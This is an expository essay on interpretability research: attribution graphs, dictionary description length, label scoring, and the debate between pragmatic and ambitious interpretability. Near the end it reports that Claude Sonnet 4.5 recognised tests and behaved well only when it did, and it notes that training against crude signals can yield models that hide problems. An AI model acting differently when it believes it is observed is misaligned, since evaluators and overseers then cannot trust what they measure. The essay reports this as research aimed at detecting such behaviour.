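The graph for 36 + 59 has one path that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 and 6, but Haiku answered 91. Only the last digit changed in both cases, so the results support the separation between the paths better than they support the exact prediction.

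Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader checks on the 18-layer model. Across 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. They then made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, especially in the size of the effects. The proofs about small transformers had a similar difficulty, but there often only the provable limit on the error grew from layer to layer, not the measured error itself.

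The error terms are another gap, since nobody can interpret them and the graph doesn't show where they come from. In one representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest started at error terms. With ordinary transcoders, one for each layer, 37% traced back to the prompt. When Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

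Freezing the attention patterns leaves even more unexplained on some prompts. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show the interesting part, which is that an attention head went back to that word because "Aunt" came before it. By contrast, the programs that Hayes and colleagues wrote for attention heads reproduce where a head attends but not what it copies.

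The graph includes only active features, so it leaves out some causes. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the model invents an answer about someone unfamiliar, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features were inactive. Researchers can find such features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented "Michael Batkin", but they first have to suspect that an inactive feature matters.

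Graphs built from cross-layer features can also leave out steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, a graph made with one transcoder per layer had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, and Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in the first layer. The shorter graph is much easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept gradually, the graph misdescribes that process.

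Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. Even in the successful cases, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. By the causal standard, the method has established some coarse steps on particular prompts, such as the one through Texas, but most individual arrows remain hypotheses. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weight models, so people outside the company can test such hypotheses.

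### Whether a dictionary is short

A dictionary can easily be larger than what it describes. One published dictionary for GPT-2 has 25,000 features for a point in the model where 768 numbers represent each token. Its decoder alone contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, while a whole layer of GPT-2 has about 7 million weights.

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue that such a dictionary can still compress the activations. They imagine sending the activations to a friend in two parts: the decoder, and a message for each token that gives the active features and their strengths. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the message needs at most about

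L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

bits. The GPT-2 dictionary has 65 active features per token. With 7 bits for each strength and log₂ 25,000 ≈ 14.6 bits to identify each feature, this comes to about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376. The comparison flatters the dictionary somewhat, because its reconstruction captures only 93% of the variance.

We send the decoder only once, so its length matters little if there is enough text. At 8 bits per number, it takes about 154 million bits, and saving 3,971 bits per token offsets this after roughly 39,000 tokens. That is a small amount of text for a computer, but a person who wants to understand one answer gains nothing from savings spread over 39,000 tokens and still has to learn what the features mean.

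The calculation also shows why researchers shouldn't just make features as sparse as possible. In the extreme case, the dictionary has a separate entry for every activation the model could produce, and exactly one is active at a time. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts of 128 tokens, and identifying one takes about 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the total at 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits for the strength where their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, which is still more than 1,405 bits, so their conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin.

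Sparse dictionaries also tend to split features. Suppose properties A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. A dictionary with one feature for each has one active feature on average. Another dictionary could have three features, for "A only", "B only" and "both", which lowers the average to 0.75. A penalty on the number of active features would favour the three-feature dictionary. But recording whether a feature is active takes 1 bit if it is active half the time and about 0.81 bits if it is active a quarter of the time, so the two-feature dictionary takes 2 bits and the three-feature one takes 2.43. If A and B always occurred together, a single combined feature would be better because it would take 1 bit instead of 2.

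Ayonrinde and colleagues tested description length as a way to choose dictionaries for images of handwritten digits. Features in the sparsest dictionaries looked like whole digits from the data, while those in the least sparse looked like small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description had features that looked like pen strokes, which could appear in several digits.

Feature splitting is a problem in large models. Ameisen and colleagues found twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders had even more specialised features. Researchers can work around this by grouping features by hand, but the groups they choose might not match the units the model uses.

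Besides counting bits, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that a person be able to understand each feature separately and then combine the meanings, as with "big", "blue" and "ball". Otherwise the person would have to consider how features interact, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs.

### Trading faithfulness against complexity

Pruning an attribution graph makes it simpler but less complete, and the method includes no criterion for deciding which version is the best explanation. Ameisen and colleagues use a completeness score to measure how much of the input to the important nodes a graph accounts for. One of their graphs scored 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27.

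In compositional interpretability, a framework that Gauderis and colleagues proposed in May 2026, a researcher first sets the largest error they will accept, then looks for the least complex explanation within that limit. The limit applies to each part of the network that the explanation covers, so matching the final output isn't enough. Complexity has three components: the length of the wiring diagram, the length of the parts, and the difficulty of interpreting the parts.

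The worked example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 input values and returns scores for two animals and two colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire in the diagram counts as 16 bits.

| Description of the classifier | Diagram | Weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large table | 3 × 16 | 256 × 8 | 2,096 bits |
| Separate animal and colour parts that share an intermediate step | 10 × 16 | 208 × 8 | 1,824 bits |
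| The same parts, with colour no longer using the shared step | 9 × 16 | 200 × 8 | 1,744 bits |

The last version is the shortest and the easiest to explain, because we can describe how the classifier recognises colours without mentioning animals. It is valid only if the colour scores never depended on the shared step, or depended on it so little that the error stays within the limit.

A shorter description isn't always easier to interpret, as Dhayalkar's two-kilobyte networks show. Gauderis and colleagues therefore count a shorter version as an improvement only if the bits it saves outweigh any added difficulty in interpreting its parts. They have no direct measure of that difficulty, which varies from person to person, so they suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find easy, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that compression improves the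 explanation if the code ranks structures correctly by ease of interpretation, but testing whether a given code does so would take experiments with people.

The framework is more immediately useful for showing what each method will miss. Ordinary transcoders have to match the model one part at a time, so they can't capture a regularity that spans several layers. Attribution graphs only have to match the model as a whole, so they can capture such regularities, but a feature in the graph may not correspond to any particular part of the model. The Copenhagen example illustrates both points.

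### Running the labels

The full replacement model formally meets the runnable standard, since anyone can run it on a new prompt, but it agrees with the original model on only half of the harder tokens. The local version agrees perfectly, but running it on a new prompt requires first running the original model to get the error terms and attention patterns. The "ideal observer" models of vision were similarly dependent, since someone had to give them the right categories.

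In both cases, what runs is a large set of numbers. The words that people actually read, such as "Texas" or "say a capital", do not run. Simulation scoring is a way to make them do so. Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023 for the units of GPT-2:

1. One language model receives passages of text with a unit's activations and writes a short label.
2. Another model, the simulator, receives only the label and some text, and predicts how active the unit will be on each token.
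3. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Bills and colleagues used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 MLP units in the largest version of GPT-2. Only a little over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or higher.

A wrong label can still get a high score. Suppose a feature responds only to "Austin" and its label is "capital cities". If no other capital appears in the test passages, the label will predict the activations perfectly. A correct label can also get a low score if the simulator applies it badly. Because the score is a correlation, it ignores scale. Predictions at half the true strength would score a perfect 1, although a model that received those values might behave quite differently. The score also doesn't test how the feature affects later layers.

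Leo Gao, lead author on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformer work, supports a stricter test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Researchers would replace the model's real activations with the simulated ones and check whether the model still works. This would test labels in the same way that replacing attention heads with code tests explanations of those heads. Gao writes that every current technique scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests for now.

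Ameisen and colleagues scored their features with two newer measures that also rely on a language model, and larger transcoders did better on both. They still found labels written by people more reliable than automatic ones, though people make mistakes too. For arithmetic, the team could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and they discovered that they had mislabelled some features when they had only seen text examples. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to sums that end in 5, when it was for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Such a mistake would be much harder to catch in a feature related to refusing harmful requests, because nobody can list every case.

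Other researchers now skip the dictionary of labels and train a language model to describe activations in words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* covers several such methods, including LatentQA, which fine-tunes a model to do this. The descriptions are easy to read and can include predictions about what the original model will do. But *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects that the second model can make up thoughts the first never had, and that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given sentence. If we count the second model as part of the explanation, we have also explained one large network with another.

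### A comparison of four families of methods

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) judges four families of methods by general scientific criteria: falsifiability, reproducibility and predictiveness. A method is reproducible if it finds the same mechanism across repeated runs and small changes, and predictive if it lets researchers anticipate failures.

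| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

Probing uses simple classifiers, and "attention" refers to explanations based on pictures of where a model attends. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that experts have chosen, then bases its answer on those estimates. In one such model, which grades arthritis from knee X-rays, predictions improved considerably when experts corrected its concept estimates. But experts have to choose new concepts for almost every task.

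Sparse autoencoders do badly on reproducibility because their features depend on the training method and data. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. Lee and colleagues also cite a feature for refusing requests that appeared with chat conversations but not with ordinary web text. The same change to a feature may also steer a model successfully on one input but fail on a similar one.

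Lee and colleagues illustrate the difficulty using a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and chooses the masculine form. Suppose one unit controls that choice. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man a doctor, we can't tell whether the unit represents being a doctor, which would suggest bias, or being male, which would not. Ablating the unit wouldn't help, because both interpretations predict the same result. Researchers need examples where only one of the two is present, such as a female doctor or a man with another job.

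The ratings are judgements based on earlier studies and follow no scoring procedure, so another rater could easily change a "maybe" to a "yes" or "no". They partly agree with the conclusion, under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's framework, that autoencoder features may be too easy to vary. None of the three criteria concerns length, so a method could satisfy all of them and still produce explanations too long to read.

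### Useful results or complete understanding

Neel Nanda's interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should worry less about such standards and more about whether its methods help with practical problems. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, which it considered far out of reach, and now works on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. It measures progress with proxy tasks, which are concrete tests where success would suggest that the real goal is closer.

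The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. For much of 2024, it worked to lower reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity and succeeded, but nobody could say what this meant for understanding the model. The team learned more from proxy tasks. It had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to perform better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. It also got poor results when it used features to make a model forget something.

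The main example of success in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) comes from Anthropic. Before the company released Claude Sonnet 4.5, its usual tests found a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour. The model had become good at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers found a direction in its activations associated with recognising a test, and when they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda stresses that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

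Gao replies that a partial fix may stop working without warning if nobody knows why it worked. He compares the pragmatic approach to finding a bug by printing out a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. He adds that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models that differ from today's. He thinks the field can measure its progress towards full understanding, and points out that circuits in weight-sparse models are far simpler than the one researchers found in 2022 for indirect object identification. He suggests fully interpreting a model like GPT-1 as a next step, but concedes that complete understanding may be impossible.

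One reader of Gao's post doubts that the goal of a complete explanation makes sense, because models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model changes the answer. If "complete" means only that explanations should be more robust than they are now, the reader sees little difference from the pragmatic view. Another reader replies that there is a difference. If developers use a crude signal to select or train models, they may end up with models that still have the problem but no longer trigger the signal. A deeper account could let developers correct the cause and might be harder to evade.

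*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues instead that interpretability takes a lot of resources. If people compare it on practical tasks with less demanding methods that never look inside a model, only the work that wins those comparisons will survive, whether or not it produced any understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that both camps get something right and both miss something. It credits the pragmatic side with testing its ideas against actual behaviour.

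The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious work to stop, and its classifier experiment tested more than whether dictionaries are useful. If the dictionary had captured the concepts the model relies on, we might have expected the classifier to do better on unfamiliar data, so the classifier's failure is also some evidence against the dictionary as an explanation. The Sonnet result depends on a causal claim, because the 8% figure shows how the model would behave outside a test only if subtracting the direction removed the model's recognition of the test and did little else. To check that, researchers would have to find out what else the direction affects.
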